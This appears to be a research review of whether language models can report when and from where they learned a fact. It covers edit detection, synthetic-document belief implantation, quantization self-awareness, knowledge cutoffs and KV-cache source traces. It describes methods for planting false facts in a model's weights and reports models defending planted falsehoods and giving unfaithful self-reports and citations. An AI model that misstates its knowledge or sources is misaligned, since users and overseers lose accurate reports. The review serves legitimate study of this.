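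The scores depended heavily on the editing method. For the model GPT-J and one set of questions, a classifier using only the activations had an F1 of 96.8% for edits made with the ROME method, but 49.7% for edits made with MALMEN. The same classifier scored 48% on a model with no edits. Adding the output probabilities raised the MALMEN score to 76%. ROME is probably so easy to detect because it makes the model unusually confident in the new answer. If so, the classifier detects a side effect of the editing method and could miss a fact added without that side effect. The experiments did not cover facts added by ordinary fine-tuning, the method used for the overnight training in the greenhouse example.

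These classifiers also need a list of facts to check. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* by working from the altered weights. They trained the rest of the edited layer to produce the inserted answer from those weights, without a question as a prompt. For edits made with ROME and a close variant, this recovered the inserted answer at least 88% of the time in all four models they tried, and up to 99%. Removing the strongest components of the altered weights restored the original answer for up to 94% of edits in GPT2-XL and up to 63% in Qwen2.5.

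So the old fact can survive an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found a single set of weights that many different edits rely on. Masking those weights reversed more than 70% of edits that hadn't been used to find them. They conclude that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, suppress the old knowledge instead of overwriting it. These findings are useful to someone who suspects tampering and can inspect the weights. A model answering a question in a chat uses its weights but can't examine them in this way.

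### Facts the model no longer gives

Ordinary training can leave a similar trace. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time, then tested it on the earlier ones. The model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when the training repeated one statement per fact, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples per fact. In a further experiment, whether the model retained an early fact depended mainly on how the researchers had taught the later ones.

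O'Neill and colleagues also measured how probable the model considered a plain statement of each fact. They expressed what was left of the original gain as a share:

remaining share = (log-probability now − log-probability before training) ÷ (log-probability just after learning the fact − log-probability before training)

In 54 cases across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact. In these cases, a median of 69% of the gain remained, and 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. The model seems to have kept much of the effect of training, but often to have answered with material from newer facts.

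If such a model told a user that it had never learned the fact, it would be wrong, even though it could no longer recall the fact. The finding has limits, however. O'Neill and colleagues tracked only one statement per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers. Training also did more general damage, lowering the model's score on unrelated test questions from 81% to 62.3% even with varied examples. Calculating the remaining share also requires a copy of the model from before the training, which the model can't access when it answers.

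### How faint is the trace of a single text?

Detecting when a model learned a fact is easier when the training data covers six groups of thousands of people, or repeats the fact dozens of times. But much of what a model learns in pretraining comes from text that appears only a few times among trillions of words.

Under the right conditions, a model can recognize a sentence after one exposure. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on 600 new sentences, once each. Almost all of them then predicted a studied sentence better than an unfamiliar one in nearly every comparison. In a longer test, one model saw the sentences three times and was then trained on new text. Its ability to complete the sentences fell steeply within ten updates, while its recognition of them held up much better. An overnight session on a few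 dozen facts would be much more like this training than like pretraining.

The trace is far weaker in a realistic training run. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose data and training recipe are public. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each pair. They then compared the resulting model with the official one, which had trained on the same data without the insertions. When a document was new to the model, seeing it once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs.

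Comparison with the official model gives clear evidence about the inserted documents as a whole but poor evidence about any one of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it identified only 3.8% of them. Without the official model, the average log-probability separated inserted documents from the others with an AUROC of 0.519, barely better than guessing. A model reporting on itself has no such copy to compare against, but it does have its activations, which Banaei and colleagues did not examine. Repetition makes documents much easier to identify. For scientific papers, the share identified rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight, although the second figure comes from only about a hundred pairs. Dennis and colleagues write roughly twenty practice exchanges for each fact, so their overnight training should leave a much stronger trace than one passing mention in pretraining.

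The age of a document was even harder to determine from the finished model, because early and late documents ended up with about the same gain in log-probability, roughly 0.018 per token. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates gained 0.0843 per token at their peak and kept 21% of that gain to the end. Those inserted after update 20,000 gained only 0.0217, because the training steps had become smaller by then, but kept 82%.

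A text can also become more probable to a model that has never seen it. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of training gained 0.0421 per token because the model had trained on similar papers. Training on a particular paper added only another 0.0232. Familiarity with a subject could therefore easily be mistaken for memory of a specific source.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, reached a similar conclusion without inserting anything. The study used 747 sentences from six novels and two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with exact counts of how often each sentence appeared in each family's training data. Models were only slightly better at predicting sentences that were more common in their own family's data than in the other's. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the rank correlation between extra copies and prediction error was about −0.08.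 The trace of exposure became strong only above roughly a thousand copies. Sentences repeated that often were famous lines, common in both sets of data, so Nik Khah could not separate the effects of exposure and fame.

The order in which a model saw its pretraining texts can be detected across enough examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another by checking whether the suspect model gives higher probability to texts that came later in the original model's training. The test was run on more than forty fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, chance would produce a correlation between probability and training order as strong as the one observed at most about once in a hundred million times. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, explains why this works. A model's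 prediction of a text improves sharply soon after it trains on that text, then gradually worsens as it trains on other texts, so later texts tend to leave stronger traces. The test can detect this tendency because it pools many texts, whereas the botanist is asking about one fact.

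## Does a model notice that its knowledge or weights have been changed?

A model usually doesn't notice these changes unless researchers train it to. Models have defended false facts that researchers planted in their weights, and have failed to report that their weights had been stored at lower precision. Some have misdated the end of their training data by a year or more. Almost none of these experiments tested whether a model could say when it learned a particular fact, which is what the botanist wants to know, but each tested something a model might use to answer her.

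### Planting a false fact

*Synthetic document finetuning* implants a fact by training a model on many generated documents that treat it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model generates ideas for documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises them. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They implanted one fact at a time and, as in the greenhouse example, trained only a LoRA adapter.

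The 24 false facts fell into four classes. Two of the classes depend on the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | News in the training data |
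| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method. For prompting, they put the claim in the system prompt, using the most effective of twenty versions written by Claude. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the false facts, even in tasks that involved them only indirectly. For example, the researchers tested the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F by asking the model for smart oven code.

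Belief usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For the egregious facts, the documents had to be more varied. On one of these facts, the model's answers to open-ended questions agreed with the false claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

### Telling the model that something is wrong

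The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This greatly reduced belief in claims from the system prompt but only slightly reduced belief in claims from synthetic documents, probably because the model can disregard text in its prompt but has no such text to disregard when a claim is in its weights.

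In another test, the model had to find the error in a passage containing the false claim. After training on synthetic documents, it usually missed the error, except when the claim was among the least plausible. In four rounds of debate with Claude, prompted models often gave up their false beliefs, but the trained model kept most of its own and sometimes defended them with details from the invented world.

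Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to think critically for up to thirty steps. It changed position partway through in at most 10% of its reasoning traces.

Models held the egregious facts least firmly. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model could have done this by comparing the claim with the physics it learned in pretraining, without noticing that it had been changed. All the facts were taught by the same procedure, so a model that detected the procedure should also have doubted the story about Indonesia.

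These tests provide indirect evidence about memory state because their questions covered what was true, not when the model had learned it. Someone who heard this morning that a colleague has retired can fully believe it and still remember when they heard it. A model could also reject a claim as absurd and have no indication of when the claim entered its weights.

### Warnings in the training documents

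Slocum and colleagues also began every synthetic document with a warning that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version specified which parts were untrue. Both versions reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model easily recognised that such a document was untrustworthy when asked directly.

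This matters for provenance reports because a warning is information about a source. The experiment gives the botanist reason to doubt that the assistant could later say where the name Pelican came from, even if the overnight training material mentioned Monday's conversation. But the experiment tested whether warnings changed what the model believed, not whether the model could repeat them later.

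In one variation, the researchers stopped the model from adopting the false facts by training it on conversations whose system prompt described the facts as false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer expressed the beliefs. Teaching a model about the technique first, by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning, did not make it less likely to believe the documents that followed.

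### Asking the model what it was trained on

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can report which facts it learned recently. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been finetuned on some false information and asked them to identify it. One model replied that it was hard to say without details, then gave the ALS drug Relyvrio, the subject of a planted fact in the study, as an example of a topic where errors might occur.

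Models also mentioned the planted fact about as often when the researchers described the recent training as *true* information. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the topic was simply more salient, meaning it came up more readily. It also came up in answers to loosely related questions. Mixing in web pages reduced the effect. Adding a marker to the start of each synthetic document, without training the model to produce it, almost eliminated the effect. The main experiments used both measures.

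Salience might still help a model guess what it learned recently, but only unreliably, because a subject that dominated much earlier training could come to mind just as easily. The question also included the fact that the training was recent, so the model did not have to judge when it happened.

The researchers also tested whether planted falsehoods looked different inside the model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, then trained probes to separate true from false using these and 20 facts they had not planted. Including planted true facts kept the probes from succeeding just by detecting synthetic training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. When the researchers left out the planted true facts, a probe could use any sign of synthetic training,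 but it still missed every false event after the cutoff. The model may therefore have had no simple signal that would have led it to doubt the most plausible false facts.

### Can a model tell that its weights are less precise?

*Quantization* stores a model's weights at lower precision, for instance 4 bits per number instead of 16, to save memory. It adds no facts, so it is a useful test of whether a model can detect a lasting change to its weights when nothing in the prompt reveals the change. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, ran this test on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients do not recognise their own impairments.

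Izawa and colleagues asked each model whether anything inside it had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether those weights used 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question had 240 versions, which varied the wording and the order of the answer options. Even the original 16-bit models could not answer reliably, so they tested whether quantization changed the answers.

Quantizing the models from 16 to 8 bits made no meaningful difference to their answers. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported being quantized more often, while the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B changed little. The answers also varied widely with the quantization method. Showing a model one of its own earlier responses did not consistently help.

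The comparison with a neurological impairment is weak for many of the 8-bit models, which performed about as well as the originals on standard tests. Some other versions were badly damaged. The simplest 4-bit method, which rounds each weight to the nearest available value, cut Qwen3-32B's score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark from 69.1 to 25.8. Izawa and colleagues attribute the scattered changes in the 4-bit models' answers to this kind of damage, not to awareness of it.

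The models' activations, however, contained a clear signal of which version was running. When the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions received identical questions, a probe identified the version with nearly 100% accuracy from the first quantized layer through the middle layers. Its accuracy fell in the final third of the layers but stayed above 80%. Before the first quantized layer, it was right 33.3% of the time, the same as guessing. The signal was almost absent from the text the models wrote. When the researchers fed each version's answers to the 16-bit model and trained a probe on the resulting activations, the probe was right just under 40% of the time.

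Like the probes for training order, this probe learned from labelled examples. A model answering a question runs on a single set of weights and has no others to compare them with. It may be unable to interpret even a strong signal if it has never had a chance to learn what the signal indicates.

### Learning to read the signal

Izawa and colleagues then attached the same LoRA adapter to all three versions of a model and trained it to answer with the correct number of bits. The prompts were identical across versions, so the adapter could succeed only by responding to a difference inside the model. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, including on 20 question wordings not used in training. When they repeated this with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance.

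But the adapter had learned to match particular patterns to particular answers, not to recognise quantization in general. The researchers had trained it on models quantized with GPTQ, and it failed on models quantized with two other methods, where every 8-bit model answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when they kept GPTQ but changed the group size, the number of weights that share a scaling factor. Training on two methods together did not fix the problem. Training also made the 16-bit originals report being quantized more often.

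The same could be true of the model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained to name the stage in which it learned an alias. Neither study tested this, but an assistant trained to recognise facts from its overnight sessions might therefore start giving wrong answers if its developers changed the training recipe.

Models recognised quantization from text more easily when they could compare answers. After training, they could pick out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time when shown one answer from each version. When they judged a single answer, training raised overall accuracy only from 33% to about 38%. A model may likewise find it easier to say which of two facts it learned more recently than to say when it learned either one.

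All of these models answered without reasoning first, and Izawa and colleagues suggest that reasoning might help. They also point to earlier work in which models described behaviour that finetuning had taught them. But describing a tendency is a different task from reporting when the model learned a fact. A model trained to take risks could describe that tendency by considering what it would do. This would not reveal when it learned the tendency, because two models that learned it a year apart could be equally inclined to take risks.

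### What models say about their own cutoff

A model that can't detect when its weights changed may still state its knowledge cutoff when asked, as many models do. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared these stated cutoffs with what the models actually knew. They used 1,713 questions about hard-to-predict news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, and looked for dates after which a model's answers abruptly got worse.

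| Model | Cutoff the model states | Cutoff the developer states | When answers became worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
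| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

GPT-4o stated its cutoff correctly, but it could have been repeating a date it had learned. Llama gave its developer's date, even though its answers were already worse for events months before then. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, about two years too early, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to either very cautious training or poor self-assessment. It may instead have picked up the date from text about OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which had that stated cutoff.

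*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o behaves as if its stated cutoff were exact and denies knowing about anything that happened from November 2023 onwards. Yet a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its official cutoff. A denial may therefore reflect what a model has learned to say about its cutoff rather than what is in its weights.

A model's knowledge doesn't end on a single day. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4's answers averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 after that. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes similar unevenness in small OLMo 2 models, which gave up-to-date answers to some questions and outdated answers to others across 18 facts that change over time. A model working out its cutoff from its own knowledge could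 therefore reach different dates depending on which facts it considered.

### Answering from a remembered date

A model that remembers its knowledge cutoff can use that date to judge whether it knows a fact, instead of checking whether it does. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a test of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. One question asked the model to choose the right value, and another let it label its choice as known or as a guess.

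Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but the model continued to claim knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, much closer to its official cutoff of December 2023. Qian and colleagues conclude that models stop claiming knowledge "at a date they believe" rather than where their knowledge ends. The 2021 boundary is earlier than the one Pęzik and colleagues found for the same model, probably because monthly financial figures are harder to retain than major news. GPT-5's knowledge and claims both ended in the quarter of its official cutoff, so its results cannot show whether it was relying on its actual knowledge or on a cutoff date it believed.

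GPT-5 knew more facts from before the cutoff than it claimed to. On 1,340 facts chosen or scored to limit the benefit of simple guessing strategies, it picked the right value 76% of the time, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. On the facts it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Some of this underclaiming may be reasonable, since a model can lean towards one of four options without being sure of it.

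When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that it was the last day of the month before the event, the share of answers it labelled as already known dropped from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The instruction invited GPT-5 to pretend, so the drop isn't necessarily a failure of self-knowledge, but it does show that a model's account of what it knows can easily change while the knowledge stays the same. With the same instruction, the share that DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled as already known rose from 37% to 46%.

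The same reliance on dates could produce a convincing report that a fact was learned recently. Suppose the assistant remembers a cutoff of December 2023 and learns about a 2026 event during overnight training. If the botanist asks whether it learned this recently, it can answer yes because the event came after its cutoff. The answer would be right, but a text-only observer that knew the official cutoff could give the same one.

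A remembered cutoff can also lead a model to deny what it has just learned. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on thousands of documents about planted events dated after its cutoff. Before this training, Llama declined to answer about 50% of the open-ended questions about these events, saying they fell after its cutoff. After the training, it still declined 20%.

The greenhouse's name has no date attached, so the assistant can't use its remembered training cutoff to work out when it learned the name. A fact with an old date could mislead it. If the botanist mentioned that her field station opened in 1931 and the assistant trained on that overnight, a model that judged by dates would wrongly tell her it had learned this in its original training.

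## How does a model decide whether an answer came from a document or its own knowledge?

In the one task where researchers have tested this directly, models relied on a trace left in the KV cache while they were answering. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found that removing the document after a model answered did not change what the model said about the answer's source, and that they could reverse what it said without changing the document. What the model says about the source therefore depends on something inside the model, but the trace may show only that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it.

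### One answer, two sources

Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document in its prompt is about France or about Canada. Asked next where the answer came from, it replies "context", meaning the document, in the first case and "knowledge" in the second. Afendulev and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The model rereads the document and checks whether it contains the answer. If so, changing the document after the answer should change the report.
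- The model checks the answer against what it knows. If so, the same answer should get the same report, whatever happened earlier.
- The model reads a trace left in the cache while it was answering. If so, moving that part of the cache into another conversation should move the report with it.

To test these explanations, they took 155 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, painters and similar topics, and wrote four kinds of one-sentence document for each. They instructed the model to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge.

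| Document | Usual answer | Usual report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

The experiment works because a token's cached keys and values depend on the text before it. The same question about France leaves different numbers in the cache after a sentence about France than after one about snow. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy cache entries from one run to another without shifting anything. They let the model answer, edited the cache, and then asked it where the answer had come from. They ran the experiment on OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

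### Changing the document after the answer

After a model had read, for example, that the capital of France is Tokyo and had answered "Tokyo", the researchers deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with one about Canada. All four models still reported "context" as the source every time. They could quote the replacement, so they hadn't missed it. Similarly, when a model had answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, inserting a document that stated the answer never changed its report to "context".

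Rereading the document therefore can't be the full explanation. Replacement is a cleaner test than deletion, because Qwen3-32B could sometimes reconstruct a deleted document from its own answer. The result also held for Wikipedia paragraphs from a dataset called DynamicQA, where models kept reporting "context" in 98.4% to 100% of cases after the researchers deleted or replaced a false paragraph.

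### Moving the trace to another conversation

The researchers then paired runs in which a model gave the same answer but reported different sources. They copied the cached question and answer from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient, and left the recipient's document in place. Every eligible report on all four models changed to match the donor's. A model whose document mentioned only snow now reported that "Paris" came from the document, while a model whose document stated the answer reported that the answer came from its own knowledge. Copying from a donor with the same kind of document changed nothing. With the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the donor's.

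The answer and the model's weights were the same before and after the transplant, so checking the answer against stored knowledge can't fully explain the report either. In a variant of the experiment, Qwen3-8B read and repeated the false claim about Tokyo, and the researchers then replaced only its cached question with one from a run about snow. The model attributed "Tokyo" to its own knowledge in every case, while Qwen3-32B did so in 25.8% of cases.

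In three of the models, most of the trace was in the question. When both runs had given the same answer, transplanting the question alone changed 75% to 100% of reports, compared with 0% to 3% for the answer alone. OLMo-3.1-32B was less consistent, and sometimes both had to be transplanted to change its report. A model may therefore register early that the document is relevant. However, "the question" here included everything between the document and the answer, even the position where the model computes the first word of its answer.

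These reports meet Lindsey's grounding condition, since changing the internal state changed the report. A text-only observer would have no reason to change its reply, because the words were the same before and after the transplant. In an unedited conversation, however, the observer could do as well as the model by checking whether the document contains the answer. The transplant also made the reports wrong, because they now described the donor's history instead of the recipient's, so a report can depend on an internal state and still be false if something has altered that state.

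### Which part of the cache matters?

A transplant copies the whole cached question and answer, so it can't identify which part affects the report. Afendulev and colleagues narrowed this down in the two smaller models, starting with the value vectors. For one set of topics, they averaged the values across the question after a supporting document and again after an irrelevant one. The mean difference between the two gave them a direction:

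d = average over facts of (v̄ with a supporting document − v̄ with an irrelevant document)

Here v̄ is the average value vector at one layer. They calculated a separate d for each layer, and did the same for the answer. They then edited each value vector v in conversations about other topics:

v′ = v + αd, to push the report towards "context"

v′ = v − αd, to push it towards "knowledge"

α sets the strength of the edit, and at α = 1 the shift is as large as the average natural difference. At α = 3, the edit reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports across all four kinds of document, while edits of the same size in random directions reversed at most 1.1%. In the conditions the researchers checked, the model could still repeat its answer and quote its document after the edit.

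At α = 1, however, the edit reversed between 0% and 43% of reports, depending on the model and the document. An unnaturally large push can control a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) addresses this problem in a related task. The models tested were more likely to accept a false claim, such as that grass is purple, when the prompt presented it as definite than when it called it a rumour. Shih et al. fitted a direction to this difference, then swapped the naturally occurring amounts along it between matching prompts. Their score adds the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete transfer would score 200%. The swaps scored 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, so the direction accounted for some of the natural effect, but far from all of it.

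Afendulev and colleagues also tested natural amounts, using a method they call clamping. They transplanted the donor's cache, then restored the recipient's original amount along the fitted direction:

v_clamp = v_D − ⟨v_D, u⟩u + ⟨v_R, u⟩u

Here v_D is the donor's value vector, v_R is the recipient's, and u is d rescaled to a length of 1. The dot product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. The second term removes the donor's component along u, and the third adds the recipient's in its place. The rest of the vector still comes from the donor. The researchers edited the keys similarly, but adjusted them to keep each key's length the same.

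If the component along u carries the information about the source, clamping it should stop the report from changing, and it almost always did. The table shows how many reports changed after each edit, in pairs of runs where one had a supporting document and the other had an irrelevant one.

| Edit to the recipient's question and answer | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the donor's entire cache | 100% | 100% |
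| Copy it, but restore the recipient's fitted components | 1.1% | 0% |
| Copy it, but restore a comparison set of components | 100% | 94.7% |
| Copy only the donor's fitted components | 97.9% | 100% |

The researchers chose comparison components that covered about as much of the difference between donor and recipient as the fitted components did. The fitted components covered only a small part of that difference; in OLMo-3-7B, they made up 11.6% of the squared difference in the values and 25.1% in the keys. Both keys and values mattered, since clamping the values alone after a full transplant still left 50% of OLMo's reports and 34% of Qwen's reversed.

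### How far does the result extend?

Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report before any edit, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that the models always identified their sources correctly. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of runs qualified, but OLMo-3-7B qualified in only 81% to 82% of runs with irrelevant facts, mainly because it refused to answer. This selection makes the effect of an edit easier to see but excludes cases in which the model was already wrong. The conversations were also short, at under 300 tokens, and Qwen's reasoning mode was off.

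All the experiments used a single wording of the source question, and a different wording could change the results a great deal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept such as "truth" into the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the insertion before asking about it, so the model could detect the concept only through its cache. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an insertion and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Across 24 versions of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 50.1%, about the same as guessing, to 84%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

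A different wording might therefore weaken the link between the trace and the report, or lead the model to rely on other information. Anyone testing whether an assistant can report its sources should word the question in several ways before drawing a conclusion.

### Was the document available, or did the model use it?

Evidence is *available* when the document contains the answer, and *used* when the document helps produce the answer. If the document says that the capital of France is Paris, the evidence is available, but the model could have given the same answer without reading it. Afendulev and colleagues expected "context" in this case and kept the runs that gave it, but they did not establish that the model had used the document. The Tokyo runs do show that the model used the document, since it would hardly have named Tokyo otherwise. But the evidence was also available in those runs,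 so they can't show whether the trace reflects availability or use.

Some evidence suggests that the trace is related to which source the model uses. When the researchers applied the fitted direction while the model was still answering, the answer often changed. With instructions to follow the document, pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from the document's value to the remembered one. With instructions favouring memory, pushing towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's the other way. Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except in the test of pushing OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%.

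The researchers also tried to separate whether the model used the document from whether the document was available, by keeping the false document and changing the instructions. The model answered "Tokyo" when told to trust the document and "Paris" when warned it might be wrong. A direction fitted to this contrast could also change the model's reports, even though the document was available both times. But the answers differed, so the direction may partly reflect the answer's content. The document also never contained "Paris", so a model that tracked only whether the document supported its answer would have given the same reports. A decisive test would need a model known to have ignored a document that supports its answer.

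In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) limited the model to one source. If the model had already learned a name, they removed it from a Wikipedia passage so that the model had to produce it from memory. Otherwise, they left it in. Probes trained on the model's activations identified the source with an F1 score of up to 0.96, while classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67.

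These probes face the same difficulty when a passage contains an answer the model already knows. One probe attributed 87.1% of such answers to the passage, but nobody knows the true share. When the passage was irrelevant, the probe correctly attributed 92% of answers to memory. Its score fell to 0.724 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer word for word, which suggests it responds partly to whether the answer is available in the passage.

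### Citations have the same problem

A citation is a provenance report too, and it can be correct even if the model never used the source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add one. They gave it the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an unrelated document. Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. This fits Afendulev and colleagues' finding that the model's internal representation of the question carries much of the information about the source.

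The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences on the citation, though they should have had a strong effect if the model cited a document because it had used it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shortcut, checking whether the document and the question mention the same thing. They studied only one model and did not trace how it produced the answer, so they can't rule out that answering and citing share some steps.

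Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could move a model's citation to the wrong source. Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words from that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the original source was still there. The citation moved to the altered passage 9.1% to 14.8% of the time across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% of the time with general web text.

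Khan and Bhuyan take this as evidence that models write an answer first and then attach a plausible citation. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model regenerated its answer with the copied words in its context and may have used them. The result does show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage that doesn't support the claim.

### When the document repeats the training data

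The source of an answer is hardest to identify when a document contains text the model already saw in training, because the model could produce the same words from either the document or its training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot* and looked for signs of it inside nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The botanist's assistant would face this problem if overnight training wrote the greenhouse's name into its weights while a note with the name remained in the attached store.

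For each model, Yu and colleagues used 250 Wikipedia passages, half of them labelled as part of the training data and half as new. They had the model continue each passage with and without the full text in its prompt, then compared its activations in the two cases. At selected layers, they reduced the difference to a single number:

shift = ⟨h with the passage − h without it, direction⟩

Here h is the activation vector at the last token, and the direction is the one along which these differences varied most. A simple classifier used the shifts and a few measures of the model's output to predict whether a passage was in the training data.

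The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the nine models. Standard methods based on the probability a model assigns to the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. Removing the output measures barely changed the results, so almost all the useful information came from the activations. When Yu and colleagues matched the two groups by topic in three models, AUROC changed by at most 0.06. On passages from books, AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.97.

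Yu and colleagues state that this doesn't reveal which source the model used for a particular answer. A model can read a passage from its prompt even if it also saw that passage in training. They also didn't ask the models about their sources, so the experiment provides no evidence about self-reports. Some of the signal may reflect how familiar a passage is. A classifier that used only the model's activations for the passage itself reached 0.72 to 0.83, and did better than the main method on both versions of Llama.

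The labels may also be unreliable. The passages labeled new came from Wikipedia text dated after 1 February 2018, but van Dort and Heuss's system prompt for Llama 3.1 gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023. Llama's training data could easily have included many of these passages. If so, the classifier may partly have been distinguishing older articles from newer ones.

On another dataset, MIMIR, the method performed no better than chance (AUROC 0.48 to 0.55). Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups coming from different collections of text. But such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart, so the failure is hard to explain and weakens the case that the method detects training on particular passages.

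### What happens once the fact has left the prompt?

None of these experiments moved a fact from a prompt into a model's weights, so any conclusion about consolidation is an inference. If the trace works the same way for consolidated facts, it would reflect where the model retrieved a fact from when it answered, not how the fact got there.

Suppose the botanist asks for the greenhouse's name on Monday and the system then deletes her original lesson from the cache. As long as the question and answer stay cached, the assistant should still say that the name came from the conversation. But if the system reprocessed the same remaining text from the beginning, without the lesson, the question and answer would get new keys and values, and the assistant might attribute the name to its own knowledge.

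By Friday, overnight training has put the name into the weights, and the botanist has opened a new chat with no note in the prompt. Answering "Pelican" should now leave the same kind of trace as any other answer from memory. The assistant would probably say, correctly, that the name came from its own knowledge, but the trace probably wouldn't help it tell whether it learned the name last night or in pretraining.

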